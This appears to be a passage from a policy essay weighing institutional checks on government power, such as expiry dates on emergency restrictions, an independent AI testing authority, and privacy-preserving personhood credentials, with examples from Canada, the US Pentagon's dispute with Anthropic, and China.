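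Canada's Emergencies Act ends a declaration after 30 days unless the government renews it, and requires a public inquiry afterwards. The time limit didn't affect the freeze, which lasted nine days, but it would have mattered if ministers had wanted to continue it. The label on Anthropic has no end date. If it had expired after 90 days, the Pentagon would have had to argue in June that the company was a saboteur to renew it, while other agencies were using Mythos. The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. This is weaker than an expiry date because a president can veto the override, while a restriction with an expiry date ends unless someone extends it.

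**Independent administration.** The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says Congress should consider an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. It also says the federal cybersecurity agency, one of the bodies responsible for the new tests, has lost a third of its staff. An independent authority would have had less motive than the Pentagon to punish Anthropic over a contract. In Canada, an independent officer could have checked each name before the banks froze that person's account. But the authority's independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss its leaders, and Trump has claimed that power over existing commissions.

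*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, describes a digital token that would prove someone is a real person without revealing who they are. Websites could not use it to link that person's accounts. The token would not have helped the Canadian protesters, because their banks already knew who they were. It might have limited the damage from the 2011 theft in South Korea, because the company would have stored fewer names.

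In July 2025 China introduced a similar-looking credential, a voluntary national "network number" that lets people log in without giving websites their names. The police issue the number, so they can still connect an account to a person. A credential protects critics only if the issuer cannot trace its use either, but then the police cannot trace a fraudster who uses one. One compromise would be to split the record between two organisations that could combine their halves only with a court order, though this would depend on courts being willing to refuse some requests.
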